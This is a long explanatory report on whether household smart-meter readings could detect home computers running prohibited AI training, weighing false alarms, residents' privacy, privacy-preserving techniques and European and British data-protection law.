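In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to get enough hardware. That seems right for the most advanced models, but it is less reassuring for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because *Covenant-72B*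 came within about a factor of two of that. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that training over the internet could make large runs harder for regulators to detect. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into decentralized training.

### What the computer is doing

An inspector who visits a flagged home might find a computer with an RTX 5090 running at full power. NVIDIA (2025) launched that series for "gamers, creators and developers", so the inspector could infer little about its use from the card alone. Someone may be rendering a film, running an AI model for their own work, mining cryptocurrency or training a model. Gaming is easier to rule out if the load has continued for days, but the earlier power measurements suggest that mining, training on one card and answering a full queue of AI requests could all draw nearly steady power.

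Lawful reasons to run a home computer hard are also becoming more common. In September 2026, NVIDIA released PAIR, a free tool that pools the idle computers on a home network to run AI models, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Launches Free Tool That Links Idle Computers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports on companies that want to use gamers' machines for other people's AI work. If either becomes popular, the share of homes with a sustained computing load will rise. A positive result would then be more likely to be correct, but a smaller share of the computers found would be of interest to a regulator.

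A home with a positive result might also be running volunteer science software. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the draft treaty's prohibited amount. A utility could not have told from half-hourly readings whether those computers were simulating proteins or training an AI model.

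The base-rate problem therefore applies again at this stage. If 20 of the 1,000 computing loads belong to a prohibited training run, the test flags 17 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, those 17 make up 0.9% of the 1,849 flagged homes. Even after inspectors have visited every flagged home and ruled out the heaters and dehumidifiers, the 17 make up 2% of the 850 homes with computers that remain.

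Inspectors would need evidence from the machine, its network traffic or its owner to identify the 17. Scher and colleagues think that power, heat and network measurements from outside a data centre give only "some clues" about the work inside, and that reasonable assurance would require cameras, inspectors or controls built into the chips. A home's half-hourly total is much weaker evidence than those measurements. If a rental company chooses the jobs, the owner may not know what the machine is running. In a run like Pluralis's, an inspector who copied everything on one computer would find training software and only one stage of the model.

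## What the same readings reveal about residents, and ways to disclose less

To look for the 1,000 computers in the example of one million homes, the utility also has to analyze readings from the other 999,000 homes. An analyst can use those readings to infer when people sleep, cook and go out. How much the analyst can infer depends mainly on the reading interval.

### Hart's warning about surveillance

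Hart began his 1989 article with Woody Allen's film *Sleeper*, in which government forces find a group of revolutionaries because power use has risen where they are working. He thought such detection had become technically possible. In one of his test homes, he could tell from the appliances in use that somebody regularly showered at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another, he could tell when somebody had made the bed, because it was a heated water bed and its heater ran for shorter periods under the blankets.

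Hart expected monitoring to spread in stages. Utilities would monitor a few homes for research, then more for billing, and eventually every home, by which time surveillance would be routine. He imagined police checking alibis, burglars waiting for someone to get into the shower, and advertisers buying lists of households that lacked a particular appliance. He argued that asking for consent would not solve the problem, because a typical customer would not understand how much the signal contained, and a customer who did understand would probably refuse.

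Almost none of the scientists and engineers Hart consulted saw any danger in load monitoring. He nevertheless recommended that the law give electricity use the same privacy as a phone call. He would have banned load monitoring except for research and possibly for governments with a search warrant.

His monitor measured power about once a second, including reactive power, so the details about showers and beds don't apply to a half-hourly meter. His prediction about billing was more accurate, since billing is the main reason most homes in several countries now have a meter that records through the day.

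### What readings every few seconds reveal

For *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues recorded the total power of three homes every second for two months. Their software grouped stretches of similar power and noted the length, size and shape of each. It then removed the power used by appliances that run by themselves, which it recognized from periods when nobody seemed to be home. To label what remained, the researchers used diaries in which residents had noted, for at least three days, every appliance and light they switched on or off.

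In one home's breakfast period, the software separated a stove, a coffee maker, a toaster and two computer screens. When the researchers plotted the same breakfast at 30-second intervals, it revealed little about the separate appliances. They also drew up a list of private questions and the interval they believed each would need:

| Question | What would suggest the answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
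| Were you at home during your sick leave? | Activity during the day | Hours or minutes |
| Did you sleep well? | No changes for at least six hours overnight | Hours or minutes |
| Did you leave late for work? | The time of the last change before leaving | Minutes |
| Did you leave your child alone? | Signs of only one person's activity | Minutes or seconds |
| Did you watch the game? | Appliance use that fits the broadcast | Minutes or seconds |
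| Did you eat a hot breakfast? | A burst of use from kitchen appliances | Seconds |

These are the researchers' judgements. They did not report how often their method answered such questions correctly, and three homes would be too few to tell. But after a thief broke into a researcher's car, the power readings proved unexpectedly useful, showing exactly when the motion-activated lights in the carport had come on.

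The best-known experiment of this kind identified films. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, used a German household's meter that recorded every two seconds. The household's television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes, and it drew about 70 W more for a white picture than for a black one. The method worked as follows:

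1. Calculate the brightness of every frame in a five-minute piece of film, and predict the television's power from it.
2. Average the predictions over two seconds, which gives 150 values for the five minutes.
3. Slide these values along the home's readings and look for a correlation above 0.85.
4. Discard matches that could come from a single appliance switching on or off.

The correlations were between 0.93 and 0.98 for the opening five minutes of two films and a television episode. Nothing else was on except lights and standby devices. The researchers then searched for 12 five-minute pieces of film using a library of 653 video files. They report finding 11 of the 12 with one false match, but their results table lists eight found and no false matches for the same settings.

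Other appliances caused many more mistakes, with an average of 35.5 false matches a day in ordinary readings from a household of four. These disappeared when the software required two pieces of the same film to match, although searching every film ever made would produce more coincidental matches.

The results also depended on the television. Greveler and colleagues tested six sets with three films and a television show. One set gave no matches, and another matched only one film. The sets were from 2011 or earlier, so results may differ for current ones.

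*Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) addressed an easier problem, identifying which of 20 channels was on. Its best method was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

None of this would work with half-hourly readings, because a 90-minute film spans about three of them and each averages out the changes between light and dark scenes. The 10-second readings available inside British homes would give 30 values for five minutes of film, which might be enough, but neither study tested that interval.

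### What half-hourly readings still reveal

It is much easier to work out whether anyone is home than what they are watching, because people switch things on and use more electricity when they are home. Becker and Kleiminger (2017), in *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements*, tested methods that need no examples from homes where occupancy is already known. The methods performed about as well on coarse readings as on fine ones, so anyone with half-hourly data for a whole town could estimate which homes are usually empty on weekdays.

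Half-hourly readings also contain information about who lives in a home. *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data* (Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues, 2014) used a year and a half of readings from 4,232 Irish homes to estimate characteristics related to the residents' social and economic status, the building and its appliances. Accuracy was above 70% for many characteristics and above 80% for some.

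As in the Iranian tests on miners, accuracy can flatter a program when one answer is more common than the other. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect program scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. In *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues report that one of Beckel and colleagues' classifiers had an MCC of 0.34 for recognizing family homes and 0.18 for large homes. These scores are better than guessing, but a landlord or insurer who relied on the classifier would often be wrong.

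Radovanovic and colleagues' own results, published in 2025, are stronger. They used a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 suburban homes in Upper Austria, and tried to classify a home from any single week. The MCC for identifying homes with more than two residents was 0.57. About half the homes were in this group, so if mistakes were equally common in both directions, the program was right about 79% of the time. The best scores, between 0.60 and 0.65, were for identifying heat pumps, apartments and homes larger than 100 square metres.

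Adding the readings together into longer intervals clearly lowered the scores only at intervals of two hours or more. With hourly readings, the MCC for predicting whether a home had more than two residents was still 0.54, or about 77% correct. A utility that moved from half-hourly to hourly readings would therefore hide more about appliance use but very little about the type of household.

The classifier's 35 inputs included each home's lowest reading and its consumption between 1 and 5 am. A search for sustained computing uses the same two figures, so a utility can't make that search private just by discarding the rest of the data.

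Income is harder to estimate. Radovanovic and colleagues cite an earlier study that was more than 70% accurate about whether children lived in a home but only about 60% accurate for income and education. If that study divided households into two equal groups, guessing would have been 50% accurate.

Schirmer and Mporas report much better results in *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, but they tested their network against neighbourhood averages. Nobody had asked the 700 London households about their income, smoking or exercise. The researchers gave every home the average for its type of neighbourhood, using 14 types with 50 homes each. From one week of half-hourly readings, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with these averages for income, 0.78 for smoking and 0.81 for regular exercise. The network may have learned only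 to recognize the neighbourhood types. Across the 14 types, average electricity use alone has a correlation of about 0.74 with average income.

These results are therefore weak evidence that meter readings can reveal whether a particular person smokes. A utility also knows every customer's address, so it could look up the type of neighbourhood without analyzing any readings.

A search for computing could reveal something about a resident's health more directly, because it would find new constant loads such as an oxygen concentrator that starts running around the clock.

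### Objections to a search, and some replies

A search for one kind of load has to process everyone's readings, and the readings that reveal a computer running at 3 am also reveal who was awake. The evidence suggests that long intervals between readings hide intimate details such as which films residents watch and what they make for breakfast, as defenders of a search can argue, but do much less to hide when residents are away or what type of household they live in.

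They can also point out that utilities already hold the data, so a search would collect nothing new. This is a reasonable reply for a network company checking its own lines, but a weaker one for anyone else. In Ireland, for example, the supplier receives only what it needs for billing unless the customer agrees to more. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (Yilmaz and Siraj, 2020) treats utilities as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow a system's rules but may still learn or leak private information from the data that passes through it.

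Having data for one purpose also makes other uses tempting. Yilmaz and Siraj mention police in Texas who used electricity records to look for people growing marijuana. Many proposed uses are much more benign:

- A study for the UK's statistics office, ONS (2014), discussed using smart-meter data to infer whether homes were occupied and how many people lived in them.
- Fergus and Chalmers want to detect early signs of financial difficulty from changes in daily routines, so that households can get help with heating.
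- HouseInc's *Smart meter data for measurement and identification of energy poverty* (2025) examines how energy use differs between households in energy poverty and others.

Each of these could do some good, but a customer who agreed to automatic billing did not agree to any of them. A search for AI computing would add to the list and, unlike most of the others, would treat the customer as a suspect.

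Hart thought this was particularly disturbing. Police traditionally learn of an offence and then look for the offender. A computer that scans everyone's records does both at once, which critics call "routinized discovery". They argue that it shifts the burden of proof, because the person flagged has to show that nothing illegal happened, and the accusation comes from a nameless program. The Siberian homeowner sued by the electricity supplier over supposed mining had to defend himself in roughly this way. He had been using heaters to dry a flooded house.

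Patients with medical equipment at home and families with damp or flooded houses are among the people most likely to be flagged by mistake, because they are more likely to have a new constant load that isn't a computer. They may also find an inspection harder to cope with than most. A utility could reduce this harm by letting customers register medical equipment, but it would then hold a record of which households include someone who is ill.

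A test for constant loads doesn't have to output anything about sleep, meals or absences. If the analyst sees only a list of flagged homes, most of the private information stays unread. But customers would have to trust the utility not to run other tests on the same readings, unless the readings never left the home.

### One yes or no from inside the meter

A meter could run the fortnightly comparison of night-time minimums itself and report only whether the rise exceeded the threshold. The utility would then receive one answer per fortnight instead of the 672 half-hourly readings it receives now. The calculation is simple enough for a cheap processor.

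Sending the utility only a yes or no would prevent it from learning when residents are out or how many people live in the home. It wouldn't prevent false alarms, and it might make them harder to challenge. Someone whose new dehumidifier triggered a "yes" would want to see the readings behind it, so the meter should store them where the household can access them.

If the utility can choose a new threshold for each question, ten yes-or-no answers can locate a steady load between 0 and 10 kW to within about 10 W, because each answer halves the range. A remote software update could also replace the question about constant loads with one about absences. The protection therefore depends on control over what the meter computes, including how many questions it answers.

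The utility, for its part, needs to know that nobody has tampered with the meter. Molina-Markham and colleagues designed a billing system that deals with a similar problem using a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has three steps:

1. At the start of the billing period, the meter commits to a set of random tags, in a form that it can't change later.
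2. During the period, it attaches a tag to each reading and sends it to a neighbourhood gateway. The gateway passes the reading on without disclosing which home it came from.
3. At the end, the meter sends the utility a bill and answers a series of challenges. It can answer them reliably only if it calculated the bill from the readings with its own tags.

The researchers suggest about ten rounds of challenges. If a dishonest meter had an even chance of passing each round, it would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. In early tests, checking a day of one-minute readings took less than five minutes. The researchers expect the same approach to work for averages, variances and maximum values. A test for constant loads would need similar calculations, but nobody seems to have built one.

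### Neighbourhood totals

A utility that only wants to know how much computing there is, not who is doing it, may not need a result for each home. Removing names from the readings isn't enough to keep a home from being identified. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* leaves out the whole year in which a home installed solar panels, because anyone who knew the installation date could have matched the readings to the building. Someone who knew when a neighbour's new computer arrived could use that date in the same way.

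Adding together the readings from several homes gives better protection. Greveler and colleagues, and also Yilmaz and Siraj, describe one method, in which each meter adds a secret number to its reading and the secret numbers in a group sum to zero. Suppose three homes draw 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 kW and their secret numbers are +5, −2 and −3. They report 5.4, −1.1 and −2.7 kW. No single report reveals what that home draws, but the reports sum to the correct total of 1.6 kW.

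Yilmaz and Siraj list several drawbacks of schemes that add up readings from a group of meters. In one scheme, the group needs new secret numbers whenever a meter joins or leaves. In another, whoever adds up the readings can work with one meter to expose another's readings. If an outside company adds up the readings without such protection, customers have to trust that company instead of the utility.

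How useful a total is for finding computers depends on the size of the group. Suppose each home's nightly minimum has a standard deviation of 40 W and homes vary independently. The table compares one load with the standard error of the change between two fortnights:

| Homes in the group | Standard error of the total | 500 W computer | 3 kW miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 151 W | 3.3 standard errors | 20 |
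| 1,000 | 478 W | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,512 W | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Real totals are less useful than this because homes share the same weather. If a colder fortnight adds 5 W to every home, the total for 100 homes rises by 500 W, just as it would if one home added a 500 W computer.

Subtracting one total from another can also reveal a single home's power draw. If 50 homes together draw 31.0 kW and the same group without one of them draws 27.4 kW, the missing home draws 3.6 kW. Anyone who can request both totals can work this out, no matter how well the individual readings are protected.

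### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to a result before releasing it. Take two sets of readings, D and D′, that differ only in the data from one home. A method M is differentially private with privacy parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Changing one home's readings can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, the result doesn't depend on the readings. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate result.

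The usual way to achieve this for a total is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and becomes exponentially less likely further away. The average size of the noise has to be:

scale = (the most that one home can change the result) / ε

If the utility counts any load above 10 kW as 10 kW, one home can change a total by at most 10 kW. With ε set to 1, the noise then has a scale of 10 kW.

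If a single home's load were released with this noise, a 3 kW miner would be well hidden. The noise is larger than 3 kW about 74% of the time. Adding the miner makes any released value at most e^(3/10), or 1.35, times as likely. If 1 in 1,000 homes has a miner, even the most suspicious value raises the estimated chance for that home to only about 1.35 in 1,000, which is too low to justify an inspection.

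The same 10 kW of noise is enough for the total of 10,000 homes, and it shifts the average by only about 1 W per home. The utility can therefore learn the average almost exactly and still learn almost nothing about any one home.

This works only if the noise is added once, to the total. If each of the 10,000 meters added its own noise with a scale of 10 kW, the errors would partly cancel, but the average would still have a standard error of about 141 W. Greveler and colleagues mention a 2012 scheme that combines differential privacy with masked readings. In such a scheme, each meter can add a small share of the noise, so that the shares add up to the amount the total needs and nobody has to see the original readings.

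Constant loads are harder to protect because an analyst can average repeated releases to reduce the noise. If a utility released a home's load every half-hour with fresh noise, a fortnight would provide 672 values. The noise in their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 kW, so a steady 3 kW miner would stand out clearly. Averaging a year of values would also reveal the 500 W computer.

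In the worst case, the privacy parameters (ε) of separate releases add up. To keep the total at 1 over a fortnight of half-hourly releases, each could have an ε of only 1/672. The noise would then shift each average for 10,000 homes by about 672 W, making the figures useless. But a single average for the fortnight, with about 1 W of noise, would be enough to estimate the amount of sustained computing.

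Other methods disguise individual readings while keeping the bill correct. Yilmaz and Siraj's software slightly changes each reading to hide whether anyone is home, but the utility still learns the home's total use. The 500 W computer would add 360 kWh to that total over 30 days, so this method could protect a household's routine without hiding its computer. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) tests learned defences against several disaggregation methods, and the results vary considerably between appliances and methods.

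Hart suggested using a storage device, such as a battery, to create random steps in a home's power use. He also saw the drawback that the first people to install one would probably be those with something illegal to hide.

### Counting computers without naming homes

A utility could combine differential privacy with the test inside the meter by releasing only the number of homes that answer "yes". One home can change that number by at most 1, so with ε at 1 the noise has an average size of one home. If F of N homes answer "yes", and the test has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the estimated share of homes with a computing load is:

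p = (F / N − f) / (s − f)

In the earlier search of one million homes, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it flagged 10,840 homes. The formula gives p = 0.001, or 1,000 homes, which is correct. The noise changes this estimate by about one home.

The privacy protection would add very little error compared with uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.1% and the utility assumed 1%, the test would flag 11,839 homes and the estimate would be about 2,200, more than double the right answer. To measure the rate well enough, the utility would have to check a large sample of homes, perhaps with volunteers.

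Such a count could show that sustained computing was becoming more common, or that one district had far more of it than another. Large concentrations would be obvious. When the power company in Dagestan cut off the internet in two villages, the load fell by 3.2 MW, 320 times the 10 kW of noise in the example.

But differential privacy prevents anyone from identifying a particular home, because it protects a household with a hidden mining machine exactly as much as its neighbours. A government enforcing the draft treaty's limit on clusters would need to find particular machines, which would require someone to examine unprotected readings or other evidence. The government could still use protected totals to decide where to search, and leave the readings of most homes unexamined.

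## European and British rules on using household meter data

A European utility that already holds half-hourly readings still needs a legal ground for searching them for signs of home computing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Energy law adds narrower rules on which readings a company may have. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a search, so it is somewhat uncertain how these rules would apply.

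### Why readings are personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. Half-hourly meter readings contain no name, but the utility stores them under a meter number linked to an account and an address. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 12/2011 on smart metering* (2011), the EU's national data-protection authorities jointly concluded that such readings are personal data. They argued that the meter number singles out the account holder and that suppliers use the readings to make decisions about that person, such as how much to charge. They added that a home's pattern of use might identify its meter even without the number. The opinion interprets the directive that preceded the GDPR, but both laws define personal data in nearly the same way.

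The authorities also considered that a company has collected readings even if they stay in the meter. On that view, a test that runs inside the meter and reports only yes or no still needs a legal ground, although it would be easier to justify than sending out every reading.

The Smart Energy Code Company, which administers the rulebook for Britain's smart-meter network, notes that the person with rights over the readings is likely to be whoever lives in the home, even if someone else pays the bill. A landlord who pays for a tenant's electricity therefore can't consent to a search of the readings on the tenant's behalf.

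### Finding a legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data, and a company needs at least one of them:

| Ground | Would it cover a search of every customer? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Only for customers who agree, and people hiding a computer would refuse |
| Contract | No, because a supplier can deliver and bill electricity without searching |
| Legal obligation | Only if a law requires the search |
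| Vital interests | No, except perhaps in an emergency such as a fire risk |
| Public task | Only if a law gives the company that task |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly, if customers' rights don't outweigh them |

The contract ground for processing data is narrow. The Article 29 Working Party explained that if a contract requires only a quarterly bill, the supplier can't use that contract to justify taking readings more often.

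Most private companies would try to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The company has to show that it has a real interest, that the search is necessary for that interest, and that customers' rights don't override it. A network company worried about an overloaded transformer has a good case, but a supplier looking for AI computing has a poor one because it loses nothing when customers pay for the electricity they use. Customers can also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

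### Purpose, quantity and storage

Under Article 5, a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes and the consequences for the person. Finding an overload is close to a network company's original reason for having the readings. Using billing data to detect AI training has little to do with billing and could lead to a home inspection, so it would probably need consent or a law that specifically permits it.

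Article 5 also limits the data to what the purpose requires. A year of half-hourly readings is 17,520 values per home. Comparing nightly minimums across two fortnights needs only 28 nights of readings, or 224 values if the analyst uses midnight to 4 am.

A utility could use even less data by starting with 28 daily totals per home and looking at half-hourly readings only where the total had jumped. The 500 W computer would more than double the daily total of the ordinary house in the earlier example. This approach would miss some smaller computers, but the utility would examine the daily routines of far fewer households.

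The rules also let a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them. The Article 29 Working Party thought 13 months might be appropriate for comparing one year with the next, but only for customers who had agreed to such a service. A search that corrects for the seasons by looking back a year would need about 13 months of data.

### Health data and suspected offences

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and several other kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The *Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor on the Commission Recommendation* (2012), by the EU institutions' privacy adviser, suggested that detailed meter readings might one day reveal insomnia, a kidney problem or the use of a medical device.

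It isn't obvious when a meter reading becomes health data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from them. The name of an official's spouse, for example, can reveal the official's sexual orientation. A new 350 W load is more ambiguous because it could be an oxygen concentrator or a dehumidifier. But if an analyst labels a home "probably medical equipment" to rule out a false alarm, that label is almost certainly health data. A register of medical equipment would need an Article 9 exception too, most likely explicit consent.

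Article 10 restricts data about criminal offences to official authorities and to companies that a law specifically authorizes. Stealing electricity is an offence, but running a computer at home is not. If a country adopted something like MIRI's draft treaty and made large unapproved training runs illegal, a list of homes suspected of hosting them might also fall under Article 10.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

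Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. Cutting off a home's electricity would certainly qualify, and moving the household to a much more expensive tariff probably would too. Sending a letter to ask about a new load probably would not. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law that includes safeguards authorises it.

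A company can't avoid Article 22 by having another company take the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. It argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

A company that sold utilities a list of homes suspected of sustained computing would be in a similar position. The list itself would probably count as the decision if the utility moved nearly every listed household to a business tariff, but probably not if an employee examined each case and often rejected the suspicion. That review would matter a great deal, because most flags in a wide search would probably be wrong.

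### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A search of every customer would almost certainly need one, because it evaluates people systematically and on a large scale. The assessment must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the company will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data-protection authority before starting.

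In its *Data protection impact assessment* (2019), Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, compared three ways of giving suppliers half-hourly readings: with customers opting in, with customers able to opt out, and with no choice. It assessed several risks, including misuse of the readings by suppliers or their agents. An assessment of a search for sustained computing would also need to include the search's false-alarm rate.

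### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of these amendments had become law by early December 2026.

The most relevant proposal would have changed the definition of personal data so that information no longer counted as personal for an organization that could not itself identify the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to a research company that received meter readings labelled with random numbers. It would still have applied to the supplier, which knows the addresses. Some such recipients may already be exempt under existing law, because the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal for everyone who holds them.

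The EU's two main data-protection bodies opposed the new definition in February 2026, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. The member states also rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the current definition and that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

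The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the changes to the article's structure. For now, European utilities should plan for the current GDPR.

### What EU energy law adds

The EU's Electricity Directive (2019/944) requires each member state to set rules on who may obtain consumption data. It entitles customers to see their own readings and to pass them to other companies. Any use of personal data under the directive must also comply with the GDPR, so a company has to satisfy both laws. Fratini (2018), written while the directive was still a proposal, reported an expectation that it would take precedence over the GDPR as the more specific law.

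A 2023 EU regulation (2023/1162) standardizes how customers share readings. It defines common roles, such as the body that stores the readings and the body that records permissions, so that a company can request data in a similar way in every member state. Customers can withdraw permission and check who has had access. These rules would help a researcher test a detection method on volunteers' homes, but they don't authorize anyone to search the readings of households that haven't agreed.

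The opinions of 2011 and 2012 are more specific, though they aren't binding. In 2012, the EDPS recommended requiring explicit consent for anything beyond four purposes:

- supplying electricity
- billing for it
- detecting electricity that somebody uses without paying
- preparing the combined totals that the network needs for forecasting and settlement

Building a profile of a household for any other reason would need a separate consent. The EDPS also thought companies should normally take readings at most once a month, or once every half-hour for customers whose price varies during the day. Where a total for a street or an apartment block would be enough, he recommended metering that total directly rather than collecting each home's readings.

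The exception for unpaid electricity covers a miner who bypasses the meter, but not someone who pays for the power their computer uses. A bypass is hard to detect from household readings.

The authorities also accepted that meter readings might reveal illegal activities, but the Article 29 Working Party warned that this possibility "does not automatically legitimise wide scale processing". This warning is the closest any European authority has come to addressing the use of meter data to search for computers.

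### The Netherlands and France

In 2008, before most Dutch homes had a smart meter, the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed bills that would have made the meters compulsory. Anyone who refused one would have risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops, of Tilburg University, advised the Dutch consumers' association that compulsory quarter-hourly electricity readings would breach Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. They found that the government had not shown why it needed such detailed readings.

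In April 2009 the Senate refused to pass the bills as they stood. The version that became law in 2011 let households refuse a smart meter or accept one that sent no readings automatically. A government that wanted to use meter data to search homes for computers would also have to show that this was necessary, and the purpose would be harder to defend than running an electricity network.

The French privacy regulator, CNIL, decided in 2012 that the network company could collect half-hourly readings from Linky, France's smart meter, only with the customer's consent or when there was a specific problem on the network. Daily totals were available by default.

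CNIL later enforced the consent rule against suppliers. In March 2018 it gave Direct Énergie formal notice for presenting consent to half-hourly collection as part of activating the meter. In February 2020 it published notices to EDF and Engie. Both had used a single tick box for daily and half-hourly readings, so customers could not accept one without the other, and both had kept data for too long. CNIL closed all three cases without a fine once the companies had changed their practices.

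A search of French half-hourly readings would cover only customers who had agreed to share them, and those customers would also have to agree to the search. Daily totals cover far more homes and often show a 500 W load, but the GDPR's limits on reuse still apply to them.

### British defaults, opt-outs and consent

Britain's Data Access and Privacy Framework determines which readings suppliers, network operators and other companies can obtain, for what purposes, and what choices customers have, as the government's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme* review explains. For suppliers, the main rules are in condition 47 of the electricity supply licence. Ofgem's *Notice of statutory consultation on a proposal to modify the standard conditions* (2022) contains the text, which Ofgem adopted with minor changes. The rules depend on the period that each reading covers:

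- A month or more: the supplier may take the reading without asking.
- A day or more, but less than a month: the supplier must explain why it wants the readings and wait seven days. It may then take them unless the customer objects. Marketing can't be one of the reasons.
- Less than a day: the supplier needs explicit consent, which the customer can withdraw. Government-approved trials are an exception, with 14 days' notice and a right to object.

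Half-hourly settlement has changed the defaults. Settlement is the calculation of what each supplier owes for the electricity its customers used in each half-hour. The industry used to estimate most homes' half-hourly use from typical patterns, but is now moving to actual readings. More than one million meters had moved by the end of January 2026, according to SSE Energy Solutions' *Energy policy and regulation news February 2026* (2026).

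Ofgem's *Decision on the statutory consultation on proposals to modify electricity supply licence* (2022) sets different defaults for old and new customers from November 2022:

| Household | Default for settlement | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Smart meter fitted earlier, and no new contract since | Daily | Half-hourly or monthly |
| Smart meter fitted or new contract chosen since | Half-hourly | Daily |
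| On a tariff that uses half-hourly readings for the bill | Half-hourly | None while on that tariff |

A household that changes supplier today will share half-hourly readings unless it objects, and it can no longer limit its supplier to monthly readings. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, called this a significant reduction in people's control over their data. Responding to similar criticism, Ofgem said it was balancing that control against the benefits of more accurate settlement, which it estimated at £1.6 billion to £4.5 billion by 2045.

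Suppliers now receive many more half-hourly readings, but they may use those collected for settlement only for settlement, forecasting, and preparing their business for the new system. When forecasting, they must combine and anonymize the readings as early as they reasonably can. One company asked how many homes it had to combine, citing research from University College London that put the minimum at nine, but Ofgem declined to set a number. A supplier could not use any of these purposes to justify looking for individual computers.

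These rules may change again. Energy UK (2026), the suppliers' trade association, noted in March that Ofgem was considering whether to amend condition 47. Ofgem's *Proposed changes to simplify the gas and electricity supply licence* led to a revised licence in October 2026, so anyone relying on a specific paragraph should check the current text.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR but left the permissions in condition 47 to the licence. Three of its changes matter for a search:

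- It created "recognised legitimate interests", which include detecting crime. A company that relies on one must still show that the processing is necessary, but it doesn't have to weigh its interest against the customer's rights.
- It allows more decisions by machines alone. People can still ask for human involvement and contest the result, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data.
- It lets ministers set up schemes for customers to share their data with other companies, which could include energy data.

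The Act therefore makes it easier for a British supplier to investigate theft, but it helps much less with a search for lawful computing.

### If a supplier scanned every customer

Suppose a supplier wants to run the fortnightly comparison on all one million of its customers and list the homes that probably have a computer under sustained heavy load. No regulator has ordered this, and the supplier has no evidence against anyone.

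In the EU, a supplier searching meter data for sustained computing would have to rely on legitimate interests or consent. The case for legitimate interests is weak because the supplier has little interest in how customers use electricity they have paid for, and the search would flag thousands of homes by mistake. A data-protection authority that followed the 2012 opinion would require explicit consent. The supplier could lawfully invite customers to take part, perhaps by offering to warn them about unexpected loads, but few people hiding a computer would accept.

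In Britain, the supplier would need explicit consent to use half-hourly readings this way. One supplier, E.ON Next, promises customers on its page *Market wide half hourly settlement* that it won't use their data for other purposes without permission.

Daily readings are a partial exception. Under condition 47, the supplier could write to all one million customers, explain the search, wait seven days, and examine the daily totals of those who hadn't objected. It would still have to satisfy the UK GDPR. The letter would also alert anyone trying to hide their computing, and they could avoid the search by objecting.

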